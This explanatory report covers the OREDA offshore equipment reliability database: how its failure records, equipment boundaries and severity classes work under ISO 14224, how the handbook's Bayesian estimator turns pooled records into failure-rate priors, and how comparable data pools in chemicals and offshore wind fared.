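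OREDA could allow more scrutiny without publishing everything. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a reliability data system built on the nuclear industry's proprietary records. The commission's staff can use it, and so can plant operators that belong to the industry's institute, but the public cannot. OREDA lists no special access for regulators. It could let regulators or an independent auditor repeat the searches behind important safety studies, under a confidentiality agreement like the one its members' contractors already sign. Members might worry that a regulator would use the records against them, so they would probably find it easier to accept an auditor who reported only whether a failure rate was sound.

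## How OREDA defines and checks a failure record

OREDA links each failure record to a description of the equipment and an account of the repair. Companies can combine their records only if they agree on which parts belong to a machine, what counts as a failure and how serious each failure was. OREDA's rules on these points became the basis of the international standard ISO 14224. The project manager checks records against these rules, but a figure from the 1990s suggests that the people who collected the data often misunderstood the rules.

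### One leak, three records

In a hypothetical example, a gas turbine on a platform drives a compressor that pushes gas into a pipeline. On 3 March, gas starts to leak past a seal on the compressor's shaft. Operators stop the compressor at once, and a crew replaces the seal in 14 hours of work. The new seal has to come from shore, so the compressor is out of service for 60 hours. The work order in the company's maintenance system gives the compressor's tag number, the dates and a short note from the mechanic: "Seal leaking. Replaced and tested."

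Someone at the company then has to turn the work order into OREDA's format. Eisinger and Clavé list three types of record, which would look roughly like this:

| Record | What it would hold in this case | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The compressor's manufacturer, specification and operating conditions | – |
| Failure event | 3 March, gas leak, critical, worn shaft seal | The inventory record |
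| Maintenance event | Seal replaced, 14 hours of work, 60 hours out of service | The failure record |

Each compressor has one inventory record, however often it fails. Compressors that never fail need records too, because leaving out their hours in service would make the pool's failure rates too high. OREDA links planned maintenance directly to the inventory record, since there is no failure to link it to.

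Whoever fills in the failure record has to separate the failure's mode, mechanism and cause, which a mechanic might describe in one phrase. *Collection and exchange of reliability and maintenance data for equipment* (Selvik, 2014) gives the definitions from ISO 14224, which Selvik helped to write as technical editor. The failure mode is the observed effect, here the gas leak. The failure mechanism is the physical, chemical or other process that led to it, such as wear. The failure cause lies in how people designed, made, installed, used or maintained the equipment.

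The cause is often the hardest to classify. If a technician fitted the seal badly during the last overhaul, for example, two careful people could reasonably disagree about whether the cause belongs in ISO 14224's group for fabrication and installation or its group for operation and maintenance.

In the 2006 edition of the standard, which Selvik was describing, the minimum failure record has five fields: a record number, the equipment's identity, the date, the failure mode and the effect on the equipment's function. The mechanism, the cause and the part that failed are optional. A minimal record is therefore enough to count gas leaks but does not help an engineer prevent them. The date is the day someone detected the failure, which may be months after it happened if, for example, a valve sticks unnoticed.

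### Which parts belong to the compressor

An equipment boundary defines which parts belong to an item when engineers count its failures. OREDA draws a boundary diagram for each class of equipment, including compressors, gas turbines and control systems.

OREDA divides the equipment inside the boundary into subunits and maintainable items. The whole compressor is the equipment unit. Its subunits include the compressor itself, the power transmission and the controls. Each subunit contains maintainable items, such as the casing and the shaft seals, which crews repair or replace. ISO 14224 places these in a nine-level hierarchy, from the industry down to the individual part, with the equipment unit at level six.

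A failure record normally gives the failure mode and its severity for the equipment unit, and the mechanism and cause for the maintainable item. In the example, the compressor leaked gas because its seal had worn. An analyst can find out how often compressors leak by counting failure modes, without looking at the seals, and a maintenance engineer can look up seals in particular.

OREDA treats the gas turbine as a separate equipment unit. Total, for example, counted its gas turbines separately from the compressors and alternators they drove. If a turbine blade breaks, the compressor also stops, but the failure counts against the turbine. A failure in the power transmission, which connects the two machines, counts against the compressor.

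Control failures are harder to assign because the compressor has a control subunit and OREDA also treats control systems as separate equipment. If a false signal stops the compressor, someone has to find out which system sent it before deciding which equipment to record the failure under.

### What counts as a failure

OREDA defines a failure as the end or degradation of an item's ability to do what is required of it. According to Eisinger and Clavé, this covers the complete failure of an item, the failure of a part if the item has to come out of service for repair, and faults found during inspections, tests or planned maintenance if they need repair. It also covers failures of safety devices and of control or monitoring devices.

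OREDA excludes time out of service for planned maintenance. It also excludes shutdowns caused by outside conditions and those in which nobody finds a physical fault. A shutdown counts only if some maintenance activity was recorded.

A compressor that shuts down because the wells have stopped producing gas has not failed. If a faulty sensor shuts it down and a technician replaces the sensor, OREDA counts a failure. If the sensor gives one false reading and then works normally, so that an operator just restarts the compressor, OREDA does not count a failure because there is no work order. Requiring a work order lets data collectors rely on a document instead of an operator's memory, but it also makes the count depend partly on how thoroughly each company records small jobs.

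OREDA then puts each failure into one of three severity classes:

- **Critical:** the equipment immediately and completely loses its function.
- **Degraded:** the equipment still works, but not as well as it should.
- **Incipient:** the equipment has a defect that does not yet affect its function.

A draft of the current standard, ISO's *Petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries* (2015), has notes on borderline cases. A failure is also critical if staff must act immediately to stop the equipment, even though it could run for a short time. A degraded failure can normally wait for repair, but may become critical if nobody deals with it.

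The seal leak was a critical failure because the operators had to stop the compressor at once. It would have been a degraded failure if the leak had been small enough to leave until a planned stop in April, and an incipient one if an inspector had noticed wear before any gas escaped. The class therefore depends partly on when someone inspects the seal, so a company that inspects often should have more incipient failures and fewer critical ones than a company that waits for the alarm.

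Severity describes a failure's effect on the equipment unit, not on anything outside the unit's boundary. The seal failure is still critical even if the platform has a spare compressor and loses no production. This makes records from platforms with and without spares comparable, but the severity class does not show how much the failure cost or whether anyone was in danger.

A critical failure of safety equipment can be dangerous or safe. A shutdown valve that sticks open is dangerous because it cannot stop a gas leak. A valve that closes when it shouldn't may stop production, but it leaves the platform in a safe state. The draft refers to separate definitions of critical dangerous and critical safe failures, and a risk analyst has to know which kind a failure rate includes.

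### How the rules change the count

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A company follows 25 turbine-driven compressors for four years, which gives 100 compressor-years. The compressors have 12 critical, 20 degraded and 28 incipient failures. Their turbines have 30 critical failures, and outside conditions stop the compressors another 10 times with no repair needed.

| What the company counts | Events | Events per compressor-year |
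|---|---|---|
| Critical compressor failures | 12 | 0.12 |
| The same, after moving six degraded failures into the critical class | 18 | 0.18 |
| Critical compressor failures and outside shutdowns | 22 | 0.22 |
| Critical failures of compressor and turbine together | 42 | 0.42 |
| Compressor failures of every severity | 60 | 0.60 |

The highest rate is five times the lowest for the same machines. OREDA's rules exclude the outside shutdowns and keep the turbine separate, but the analyst must still choose between 0.12, which counts only critical failures, and 0.60, which counts all failures. A planner deciding how many mechanics to hire might want 0.60, while someone calculating how often the compressor will stop gas export needs 0.12.

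Using the wrong boundary can also make an analyst count failures twice. If the compressor rate already includes the turbine and the analyst adds the turbine's own rate of 0.30, the total will be 0.72 stops a year instead of 0.42.

Selvik and Ford (2016), in *Down Time Terms and Information Used for Assessment of Equipment Reliability*, give an example based on OREDA data for subsea control modules, the units that operate valves on the seabed. The 375 modules had 255 failures of any severity in 14.4 million hours, an average of about 56,000 hours, or six and a half years, per failure. If a third of those failures were critical, the average for critical failures would be more than 19 years. Selvik and Ford altered the data to protect confidentiality, so their numbers illustrate the calculation but should not be used as actual failure rates.

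The staff who decide whether equipment has failed may have a reason to avoid recording a failure. Selvik and Ford describe a valve that passes its test if the leakage reading stays at or below 2.0 bar. The first reading is 2.1 bar. A failed test means more frequent testing and more paperwork, so the crew may be tempted to extend the test or adjust something until the reading is acceptable.

They give no figures on how often this happens, but it would be a serious problem for a data pool because the temptation is much the same on every platform. If every company misses a fifth of its valve failures, the pooled rate will be a fifth too low however many companies join, and the extra data will narrow the confidence interval around that wrong rate.

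The exposure can be wrong too. Selvik and Ford say that because collecting subsea data by hand is slow and expensive, collectors often concentrate on failures and the repairs that follow. They may miss other maintenance, or planned shutdowns of whole fields, and count those periods as time in service. The recorded exposure is then too large, and the equipment looks more reliable than it is.

### Who checks the record

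After a member checks its own data, the project manager makes what OREDA calls a "more comprehensive check" against OREDA's data collection guideline. OREDA's software also includes quality-checking features.

OREDA does not publish a list of the software's tests. A program can easily find an empty field, an invalid code or a repair dated before the failure, but it cannot easily determine whether a leak was critical. An experienced project manager might ask why a gas turbine had no failures in four years, but would need the member's help to find out. The hardest error to detect is an omitted failure, because there is no record to check.

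Several people have already interpreted the event by the time the project manager receives a record. Selvik and Isaksen (2016), in *ISO 14224*, describe how people on site see part of what happened and enter it in whatever format their system allows. A data collector then translates that entry into reliability data, and an analyst interprets the result. In their example, "Seal leaking" could mean a few bubbles or a cloud of gas, and the data collector has to choose a severity class.

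Selvik and Ford say companies often collect the data long after the failure. If the original report lacks a detail and the people who did the repair have left or forgotten, the collector must estimate it or leave it out. Some of the information may also be with a supplier rather than the oil company.

Companies have tried to reduce manual copying. OREDA had a tool for automated data transfer by the end of the 1990s, and some members have written their own software. Such software should prevent typing errors, but it will also transfer wrong codes unchanged. A language model could save a great deal of reading by suggesting codes from the mechanics' notes, but it could not recover a cause that nobody wrote down.

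For that reason, the most useful improvements may be at the start of the process. Selvik and Isaksen recommend that companies set up their maintenance systems to make reliability data easier to collect. They also want operating and maintenance staff to see more of the benefit. A mechanic choosing from a long list of failure mechanisms at the end of a shift has little reason to choose carefully if the record only helps an analyst in another country.

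OREDA's timeline lists quality assurance of the existing database as part of Phase XI, from 2012 to 2014. It gives no results, so it is hard to know whether earlier checks had missed many errors or whether this was routine maintenance.

### From OREDA's guideline to ISO 14224

OREDA's guideline was the starting point for the first edition of ISO 14224, *Petroleum and natural gas industries*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in August 1999. A second edition followed in 2006 and a third in September 2016.

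The current edition is the third, ISO's *Petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries* (2016), which is 272 pages long and which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2022. It has 98 definitions, up from 51 in the second edition, according to Selvik's and Isaksen's presentations.

The standard sets out what companies should record and in what format, so that they can exchange data with each other and with manufacturers and contractors. It does not recommend failure rates. It also leaves out direct costs and laboratory test results, because it covers equipment in use.

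Selvik and Isaksen list five characteristics of high-quality data from the standard:

- The data are complete when compared with the specification.
- They follow the standard's definitions, data types and formats.
- People and computers have entered, transferred, handled and stored them accurately.
- They cover enough equipment for long enough to give statistical confidence.
- They are relevant to what the user needs.

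These aims are sensible, but the list sets no threshold for meeting any of them. A company could follow the standard's format and still argue about whether recording 90% of failure causes is complete enough. The aims can also conflict. Selvik and Isaksen point out that analysts often find little or no data that exactly match their equipment, but a great deal on similar equipment. Adding data on similar equipment improves statistical confidence but makes the dataset less relevant.

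Anyone can buy ISO 14224 for 227 Swiss francs, and OREDA refers outsiders to it for the details. OREDA's own guideline is still an internal document, so outsiders can learn the general rules but cannot see exactly which rules the project manager applied to a particular set of records.

### How good the records are

*Practical experience with a data collection project* (Sandtorv, Hokstad and Thompson, 1996) described what OREDA had learned in its first decade and a half about specifying, collecting and using data. According to Selvik and Ford, the paper reports that quality checks on various types of equipment found wrong interpretations or coding in 39% of cases.

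The figure is difficult to interpret because Selvik and Ford do not give the number of cases or say whether they were all the records checked or only the ones with problems. If 39% of all records were wrong, the data had a serious problem, but if 39% of the errors came from interpretation or coding, the overall error rate could have been much lower. The paper came out three years before the first edition of ISO 14224, so the standard may have reduced such errors since then.

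A high error rate in the records would not necessarily distort the calculated failure rates. Recording "corrosion" instead of "wear" as the failure mechanism leaves the number of failures unchanged, but classing a degraded failure as critical raises the critical failure rate. A useful study would report errors separately for each field and show how much correcting them changed the calculated rates.

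Total's difficulty in meeting the standard's requirements helps to explain why errors occur. Clavé reported that inventory details were a particular problem for subsea equipment, and that staff had to analyse even incipient and degraded failures. A company will usually investigate a failed turbine for its own reasons, but it has much less reason to investigate a small defect that a mechanic fixed in an hour, so records of minor failures are probably less reliable. Clavé's account covers only one company and gives no error rate, but as an officer of OREDA he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

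The treatment of human error is another weak point. In *Addressing human error when collecting failure cause information*, Selvik and Bellamy (2020) reviewed the wording of the 2016 edition and found little guidance on how to separate slips, lapses and mistakes. That edition had introduced a definition of human error, which they said was the only one in an ISO standard at the time, and connected it to the classification of failure causes.

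The differences matter for preventing the next failure. A technician who knows the right procedure but turns the wrong bolt has made a slip, and one who forgets a step has had a lapse. A technician who follows the wrong procedure, believing it is right, has made a mistake. Better training may prevent the mistake, but it will probably do less to prevent the slip. Selvik and Bellamy examined the text of the standard and did not test how people used it, so they could not say how often collectors choose the wrong category. They still concluded that the standard gives a sound basis for learning about human error. Their criticism of the standard is more persuasive than their praise because Selvik had been its technical editor.

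Repair times have a different problem, because engineers use the abbreviation MTTR for different quantities. It can stand for "mean time to repair" or "mean time to restoration", and it may cover only the hands-on repair, the repair and the delays around it, or all the time from the moment of failure, including the time before anyone noticed. For the leaking compressor, the repair time could be anything from 14 to 60 hours.

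Vessel travel time is another source of confusion. One vessel may repair several pieces of subsea equipment on the same trip, and if a collector assigns the whole journey to each repair, the total travel time is too high. If the vessel was already there for another job, the collector may record a travel time of zero, which would mislead an analyst planning a repair that needs its own trip.

Selvik and Ford calculated how much the definition of repair time could matter by running 10,000 simulations with a plausible range for each delay. For the subsea control modules, they assumed that someone would notice a failure within 20 hours. The modules were out of action for an average of 0.017% of the time when repair time included only the hands-on repair, and 0.085% when it also included all the delays. Both figures are small because the modules seldom fail.

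The difference was much larger for downhole safety valves, which sit inside wells and must close in an emergency. Selvik and Ford based this example on Norwegian test data and assumed two tests a year, so a failed valve would go unnoticed for about three months on average. The valves were out of action 0.58% of the time when that undetected period was included, but only 0.01% when just the repair and its delays were counted. An analyst who took the shorter repair time from a database and forgot to add the detection time would underestimate the valves' time out of action by a factor of more than fifty.

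To prevent this, the current edition of ISO 14224 uses "MTTRes" for mean time to restoration, which includes the time taken to detect the failure. Selvik and Ford support the change but doubt that engineers will give up the older abbreviation, which remains common in the oil and gas industry.

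## How pooled records become a failure rate

The simplest way to get a failure rate from checked records is to divide total failures by total hours. This works well when every site has the same underlying rate. Sites usually differ, so OREDA's handbooks use a method that estimates both the average rate and how much it varies between sites. An analyst can use the result as a prior for a new site, but it is often much weaker than the size of the pool suggests.

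### Why dividing all failures by all hours misleads

In *TPK4120*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Vatn (2021) shows that for equipment with a constant failure rate, dividing failures by hours gives the rate that makes the observed failures most likely. Vatn also warns that it is hard to merge records from items that have not run under identical conditions.

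Oil & Gas Journal's *Pipeline failure rates-1* similarly states that simple pooling is valid only if physical, environmental and maintenance differences between the pipelines are negligible. According to the article, people who estimate pipeline failure rates have consistently ignored the error from merging unlike data.

An invented example shows the problem. Three sites use the same type of valve:

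| Site | Failures | Million valve-hours | Site's own rate per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 9 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| C | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| All | 12 | 4.5 | 2.67 |

The pooled rate is 2.67 failures per million hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.3 if all the valves have the same true rate. Site B's rate is above that range and site C's is below it. If the three sites had the same true rate, differences this large would occur less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Site B's gas may carry sand, or site C's crew may be unusually careful.

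The pooled rate also depends on which sites send the most records. If site C had contributed ten times as many hours at the same rate, the pooled rate would have fallen from 2.67 to 0.93, although no valve had become more reliable.

### The handbook's method

The method in OREDA's handbooks, often called the OREDA estimator, comes from a 1985 proposal by the Norwegian statistician Emil Spjøtvoll. *A two-stage Bayesian procedure for failure count data* (Cunha, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, gives the formulas from the 2015 handbook.

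Suppose there are m sites, and site i has had kᵢ failures in tᵢ hours. The symbol Σ means "add up over all the sites". With time measured in millions of hours, the calculation for the three sites has five steps:

1. **Pooled rate.** Divide all failures by all hours: θ₁ = Σkᵢ / Σtᵢ = 12 / 4.5 = 2.67.
2. **Spread.** At the pooled rate, site i would expect θ₁tᵢ failures. Measure how far the sites are from their expected numbers: V = Σ(kᵢ − θ₁tᵢ)² / tᵢ. Sites A, B and C add 0.44, 16.67 and 9.39, so V = 26.5.
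3. **Between-site variance.** Subtract the spread that chance alone would produce on average, and rescale the rest: σ² = [V − (m − 1)θ₁] × S₁ / (S₁² − S₂), where S₁ = Σtᵢ and S₂ = Σtᵢ². Here chance accounts for 5.33 of the 26.5, and σ² = 21.17 × 4.5 / (20.25 − 7.25) = 7.33. The standard deviation, σ, is 2.71.
4. **Weighted mean.** Average the sites' own rates, giving site i the weight wᵢ = 1 / (θ₁/tᵢ + σ²): θ* = Σ(wᵢ × kᵢ/tᵢ) / Σwᵢ = 2.82.
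5. **Gamma distribution.** Choose the gamma distribution with this mean and variance. Its shape is a = θ*² / σ² = 1.08, and its weight is b = θ* / σ² = 0.38 million hours.

The weights in step 4 allow for two reasons a site's own rate may be far from the average. The term θ₁/tᵢ reflects chance, and it shrinks as the site collects more hours. The term σ² reflects real differences between sites, which more hours don't reduce. In this example σ² is the larger term for every site, so the sites get similar weights of 31%, 34% and 35%. The simple pooled rate would have weighted them by their shares of the hours, which are 22%, 33% and 44%.

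The gamma distribution in step 5 is a curve over all positive failure rates that describes how the rate varies across sites like these, and therefore what an analyst might expect at another one. For the three sites, 90% of the distribution lies between about 0.2 and 8.2 failures per million hours. This range is much wider than the 1.5 to 4.3 from simple pooling, and it includes all three sites' own rates.

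When the sites differ by less than chance would predict, step 3 gives a variance of zero or less, and the handbook instead uses the ordinary sample variance of the sites' own rates. Cunha reports that ISO 14224 refers to the same procedure but has a different rule for choosing the variance.

### Updating the rate at a new site

Analysts can then combine the gamma distribution with a new site's own record. If failures occur at a constant rate, their number in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution. A gamma prior combined with Poisson data gives another gamma distribution, so the update needs only addition. After K failures in T hours, the shape goes from a to a + K, the weight goes from b to b + T, and the new mean is (a + K) / (b + T).

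The prior therefore has the same effect as if *a* failures had already occurred at the new site in *b* hours. In the example, that is 1.08 failures in 0.38 million hours.

Suppose a fourth site runs its valves for a combined 1 million hours without a failure, which would take 20 valves almost six years. The estimate falls from 2.82 to (1.08 + 0) / (0.38 + 1) = 0.78 failures per million hours. Simply adding the new record to the pool would give 12 / 5.5 = 2.18.

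The lower estimate makes better use of the evidence. A million hours without a failure would happen about 0.25% of the time at site B's rate and about 61% of the time at site C's. The new site is therefore probably much more like C than B, but simple pooling cannot take this into account because it assumes that all the sites are alike.

The choice of method matters for a safety study. SIL 2 requires the valve's average chance of being stuck to be below 1%. With one test a year, that chance is 1.2% before the site has any data. Once the site has data, the update gives 0.34% and simple pooling gives 0.96%, just under the limit.

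Engineers often add a margin to the mean. Vatn (2024), in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, explains that IEC 61508 recommends a cautious estimate, set so that the true rate has about a 70% chance of being lower. Vatn approximates this estimate by adding 0.3 times the square root of the shape to the shape, then dividing by the weight. For the fourth site, this raises the estimate from 0.78 to about 1.0 failures per million hours.

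An analyst without the underlying records can also use Vatn's procedure to get a prior. A source such as OREDA gives an uncertainty interval for each failure rate, and the analyst can use a spreadsheet to find the gamma distribution that matches both ends of the interval. The analyst can then add the manufacturer's data. If the manufacturer supplies only a rate, Vatn suggests treating it as if it came from two to four failures.

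That last step can give the manufacturer a lot of influence. Suppose the valve's maker states a rate of 1 failure per million hours, and the analyst treats that figure as if it came from three observed failures. It then counts as 3 million hours of experience, almost eight times the weight of the prior from the three sites. The estimate drops from 2.82 to 1.21 failures per million hours before the new site has any operating data.

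### Why a large pool can be a weak prior

The three sites supplied 4.5 million hours of data, but the prior has the weight of only 0.38 million hours. Heterogeneity, meaning real differences in failure rate between the sites in a pool, makes the data much weaker evidence about a fourth site than about the original three.

Cunha gives a real example using OREDA data on 25 booster pumps, which raise pressure in a pipeline. The counts include both critical and degraded failures.

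| Installation | Pumps | Failures | Pump-hours | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 51,649 | 174 |
| 2 | 6 | 37 | 71,898 | 515 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 140,537 | 107 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 70,406 | 142 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 65,803 | 167 |
| All | 25 | 82 | 400,293 | 205 |

The handbook's method gives a mean of about 220 failures per million hours for these five installations, with a standard deviation of about 160. A prior with these values has the same weight as about 8,600 hours of operating data, or 2% of the hours in the pool. A year of data from one continuously running pump would therefore have slightly more weight than the prior based on all 25 pumps.

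Cunha then looked at another booster pump, which had failed 21 times in 35,981 hours, a rate of 584 failures per million hours. Assuming a constant failure rate and using the OREDA prior, the estimate is 513. Adding the pump's record to the other 25 would have given 236, less than half the pump's observed rate. A maintenance planner who used that figure would schedule far too few repairs.

Collecting more hours at the same sites does not solve the problem. If sites A, B and C had a hundred times as many hours and failures, each site's rate would be the same but much more certain. The prior's weight would fall slightly, from 0.38 to 0.31 million hours, because almost none of the difference between the sites' rates could then be due to chance.

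Adding new sites to the pool helps more than adding equipment from sites already in it. In simulations with 5 to 50 groups of equipment, Cunha found that adding groups improved the estimated prior more than adding items to each group. Cunha's model was more complicated than the handbook's, but the finding makes sense for the handbook's method too, because a tenth site gives new information about how sites differ, while a tenth pump at an existing site gives very little.

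A pool can also be strong if its equipment really is alike. An analyst may find a narrower group with less variation, such as valves of one size that handle clean gas. But narrower groups contain fewer sites, and a few sites give a poor estimate of how much sites vary in general.

For this reason, the result in the three-site example depends heavily on site B. Without it, the mean would drop from 2.8 to 1.1 and the standard deviation from 2.7 to 0.6. The prior's weight would rise from 0.38 million to 2.9 million hours, so the prior would look more certain even though it was based on less data.

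The method can give the prior too much weight when the sites' rates are nearly identical. Suppose A, B and C had three, four and five failures instead of two, nine and one. The total would still be 12, but the rates would be 3.0, 2.7 and 2.5. Step 3 would give a negative variance, and the handbook's fallback, the sample variance, would be only 0.065. The prior would then have the weight of 41 million hours, nine times the exposure in the pool, and an analyst should not let a prior count for more hours than were observed. Cunha notes that the sample variance can be too low when rates are this close.

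### What anonymisation has to keep

These calculations don't need site names, but the pool must keep track of which records came from the same site. If it released only the total of 12 failures in 4.5 million hours, users could calculate the pooled rate and its misleadingly narrow interval, but not the between-site variance.

A pool could also keep a record for each machine but remove the link to the site. For Cunha's data, treating the 25 pumps as 25 separate sites gives a mean of about 244 failures per million hours and a standard deviation of about 181, which is not very different from the correct grouping. The standard error of the mean changes more, falling from about 75 to 43. This makes the mean look more precise than it is, because the calculation treats 25 pumps from five installations as independent samples. The six pumps on installation 2 probably share a crew and similar operating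 conditions, so their 37 failures are not fully independent.

A company updating a prior with its own data also needs to know whether the pool already contains those data. Otherwise it may count the same failures twice and become too confident. OREDA's members can recognise their own records in the database, but someone using a handbook table cannot remove one company's records.

A pool can deal with the grouping problem by replacing each site's name with a random code. However, anyone who recognises one unusual turbine can then find every other failure at the same site. Using a different code for each class of equipment would reduce this risk and still allow an estimate for pumps, which requires knowing which pumps were at the same site but not which compressors were there.

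Cunha's table shows that OREDA data can stay grouped by installation without identifying the sites, since it labels the five installations only by number. Petrobras, an OREDA member, was among the thesis's supporters. Readers with only the handbook usually cannot do the same calculation.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The handbook's method assumes that each site's failure rate stays the same over time, so analysts need only the number of failures and the hours. The assumption is reasonable for equipment that is past its early faults and has not started to wear out.

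Cunha argues that the assumption is often wrong in the oil industry, where pressure, corrosion and mechanical stress wear equipment down. Offshore crews also tend to repair only the immediate fault, because a full replacement is slow and expensive. A pump repaired this way works again, but the rest of it is as worn as before.

Nuclear plants have a similar problem. *Analysis tools for reliability databases*, an account of the Swedish nuclear database TUD, describes a "mid-life crisis" in which ageing equipment stops matching the manufacturer's predictions. With the right analysis tools, the database is especially good at identifying equipment that has started to deviate. A pool can therefore help detect ageing, provided users can see more than an average rate.

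The failure rate of Cunha's booster pump, by contrast, fell from about 1,390 per million hours to about 380. Its first 10 failures came within 7,205 hours, and the next 11 took another 28,776. The constant-rate estimate of 513 therefore probably overstated how often the pump would fail in the near future.

Cunha replaced the constant failure rate with a Weibull model, in which the rate can rise or fall with age. The model's rate was below 513 at every age, and Cunha concluded that assuming a constant rate could lead to unnecessary maintenance.

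The criticism of the constant rate is convincing, but the size of the correction is not. A rate that always stayed below 513 would predict fewer than 19 failures in the period, but the pump had 21. The formula printed in the thesis also treats each failure time as a separate lifetime, although the times are running totals from the start of observation. Those supposed lifetimes average about 12,900 hours, while the pump failed about once every 1,700 hours. If Cunha's software used the printed formula, it would have made the pump look much too reliable.

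Cunha uses failure counts because, according to the thesis, OREDA doesn't provide the times of individual failures. The data in the thesis lack those times, but OREDA's full records include a date for each failure, so member companies should be able to check whether a type of equipment is ageing. Handbook readers have to accept the constant rate or use their own dated records.

### Old records and new equipment

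The handbook's formulas don't account for when a failure happened. An hour of operation in 1995 counts as much as an hour in 2009, even if the manufacturer has since redesigned the seal that caused most of the failures. Adding records of equipment that no longer exists enlarges the sample without improving the estimated failure rate.

Vatn's updating procedure for individual sites discounts old data. At each update, for example every three years, the analyst multiplies the previous shape and weight by 0.9 before adding new failures and hours. After five updates, or 15 years, the original data count 59% as much as they did at first. The factor of 0.9 is a judgement, and a site that has just replaced all its valves might reasonably choose a lower one.

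How quickly failure data become outdated depends on the technology. Marvin Rausand warns in his lecture slides *Reliability Databases* that generic data on electronic components are outdated almost before they are published. Valves and pumps change more slowly, but a new material or a move to the seabed can still make old records a poor guide.

The slides describe one way to adjust a general rate to a particular plant. Experts list the factors that affect the equipment, give each a weight, and score the plant against normal conditions. A score of 1 means normal, higher means harsher, and lower means milder. In the worked example, a rate of 2.6 failures per million hours rises to 10.2 for equipment 400 metres under the sea that has a less mature design and is tested only every five years.

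Most of that increase comes from the experts' scores. The example gives the subsea environment a score of 10, and a score of 5 would have reduced the final rate from 10.2 to 7.6. Rausand points out that the method does not specify how far above or below 1 a score should be. The adjustment is useful because it forces analysts to state their assumptions, but the result is less certain than its decimal place suggests.

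Another approach is to choose more relevant records in the first place. In *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities*, Ortiz, Ruiz-Castro and colleagues (2026) face the trade-off between relevance and sample size that Selvik and Isaksen described. They study a particle accelerator for testing fusion materials, which has few close precedents.

One proposal is for a panel to score each record for similarity in design, operating conditions and pattern of use, from 1 (completely different) to 10 (identical). The panel then uses only records that score above an agreed threshold. Scoring makes the choice of records easier for others to repeat and criticise. The threshold is still a judgement, so the panel should set it before seeing the failure rates.

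Engineers who use OREDA can answer all these criticisms as Eisinger and Clavé did, by saying that a company's own data would often be better but rarely exists. Vatn (2025) adds in *Standarder*, a Norwegian lecture on standards, that a company must collect a history of failures, repairs and improvements before it can use its own data.

The reply is a good reason to start with a pooled rate, but it doesn't justify omitting the rate's uncertainty or continuing to use the rate after the site's own record has started to differ from it.

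Analysts can also write down why they chose a particular rate. Rausand recommends a data dossier, a sheet that gives the source and justification for each number in a reliability model. In an example dossier, two sources put a gate valve's rate of failing to close at 3.3 and 1.2 per million hours, and the analyst uses the lower figure because its source is more relevant to the valve. A reviewer can see the higher figure and disagree with the choice.

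## Equipment data pools in chemicals, offshore wind and hydrogen

Other industries have copied parts of OREDA's design, with mixed results. American chemical companies began a similar pool in the 1990s, but its organizers were still looking for contributors two decades later. Operators of British offshore wind farms have pooled data since 2015, mainly to compare the farms' performance. Hydrogen companies and researchers have started several projects, which have produced few failure rates so far.

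These cases help guard against survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing lessons only from what survived. OREDA has a late fee, a steering committee and an outside manager, and it has lasted more than 40 years. If less successful pools had the same features, those features can't fully explain why OREDA lasted.

### Chemicals: rules first, data later

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), set up the Process Equipment Reliability Database (PERD) in the 1990s. More than 20 organisations took part in the early years.

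CCPS's *Bylaws for the Process Equipment Reliability Database* (1997) resemble OREDA's rules. Each participant paid an entry fee and yearly fees and had one vote on a steering committee. Companies that joined after 1 January 1998 owed a late fee. The bylaws contain no data quota, because they let the committee decide what each class of participant owed.

PERD's members had less control than OREDA's. The director of CCPS appointed the committee's chair and could overrule its decisions. CCPS could also close the database for lack of data or money, so the founders evidently saw both shortages as risks.

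The participants were also more varied. *Establishing a Data Farm to Harvest Quality Information* (Thomas and Moosemiller, 2001) lists oil, chemical and industrial gas companies, consultants, insurers and equipment manufacturers among them. Consultants and insurers could pay a fee but had no equipment of their own to report on.

Thomas worked for the gas company Air Products, and Moosemiller worked for DNV, which wrote PERD's software. They criticised earlier projects, including OREDA, for "data mining", by which they meant having people interpret whatever maintenance records existed. They proposed "data farming", in which companies decide what to record before failures happen.

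For each type of equipment, a group of participants defined the equipment's boundary, listed its functions and worked out how it could fail to perform them. Plant staff would then record only facts, such as the result of a valve test. The software would apply fixed rules to those facts to identify the failure mode, so two companies would classify the same event the same way.

PERD also dealt well with unrecorded failures. For every failure mode, each company had to state the date from which it could reliably record such failures. Suppose a company has tracked valves that fail to close since 2001 but has tracked leaks only since 2004. Its hours between 2001 and 2004 would count towards the rate of failures to close but not the leak rate. Including them in the leak rate could make it too low, because any leaks in those years would be missing from the data.

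Thomas and Moosemiller acknowledged that this careful approach delayed the start and reduced the amount of data at first. When they wrote their paper in November 2000, more than three years after the bylaws, PERD was still running pilots on a few types of equipment. By contrast, the oil companies had published OREDA's first handbook the year after they took over the project, using records they already had.

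AIChE's status page *Process Equipment Reliability Database (PERD)*, last updated in December 2016, lists the project as complete. It also describes a much simpler request for companies to send data on "equipment of their choosing" in a spreadsheet or an Access database. PERD would then calculate figures such as the mean time to failure where it had enough data.

Ten months later, AIChE was still inviting companies to learn about PERD, now through a software product, according to AIChE's *Process Equipment Reliability Database (PERD) WebEx* (2017). AIChE's *Taxonomy Purchase Form* also offered outsiders five of the classification schemes for $50 each. These schemes contain rules for describing equipment such as relief valves, but not failure rates.

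AIChE's pages don't state how much data PERD holds or why the project ended. "Complete" may mean only that the method was finished. But 19 years after its bylaws, the project was still asking companies for any data they chose to give, so it had probably not collected much. The slow start and the lack of a firm quota are plausible explanations, though no direct evidence supports either.

### Offshore wind: SPARTA

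OREDA also inspired SPARTA (System Performance, Availability and Reliability Trend Analysis), according to Bdaily's *Collaborative £850k programme to boost wind turbine tech* (2014). SPARTA's £850,000 in funding came from the Offshore Renewable Energy (ORE) Catapult, a British research centre, and the Crown Estate, which leases seabed to wind farms.

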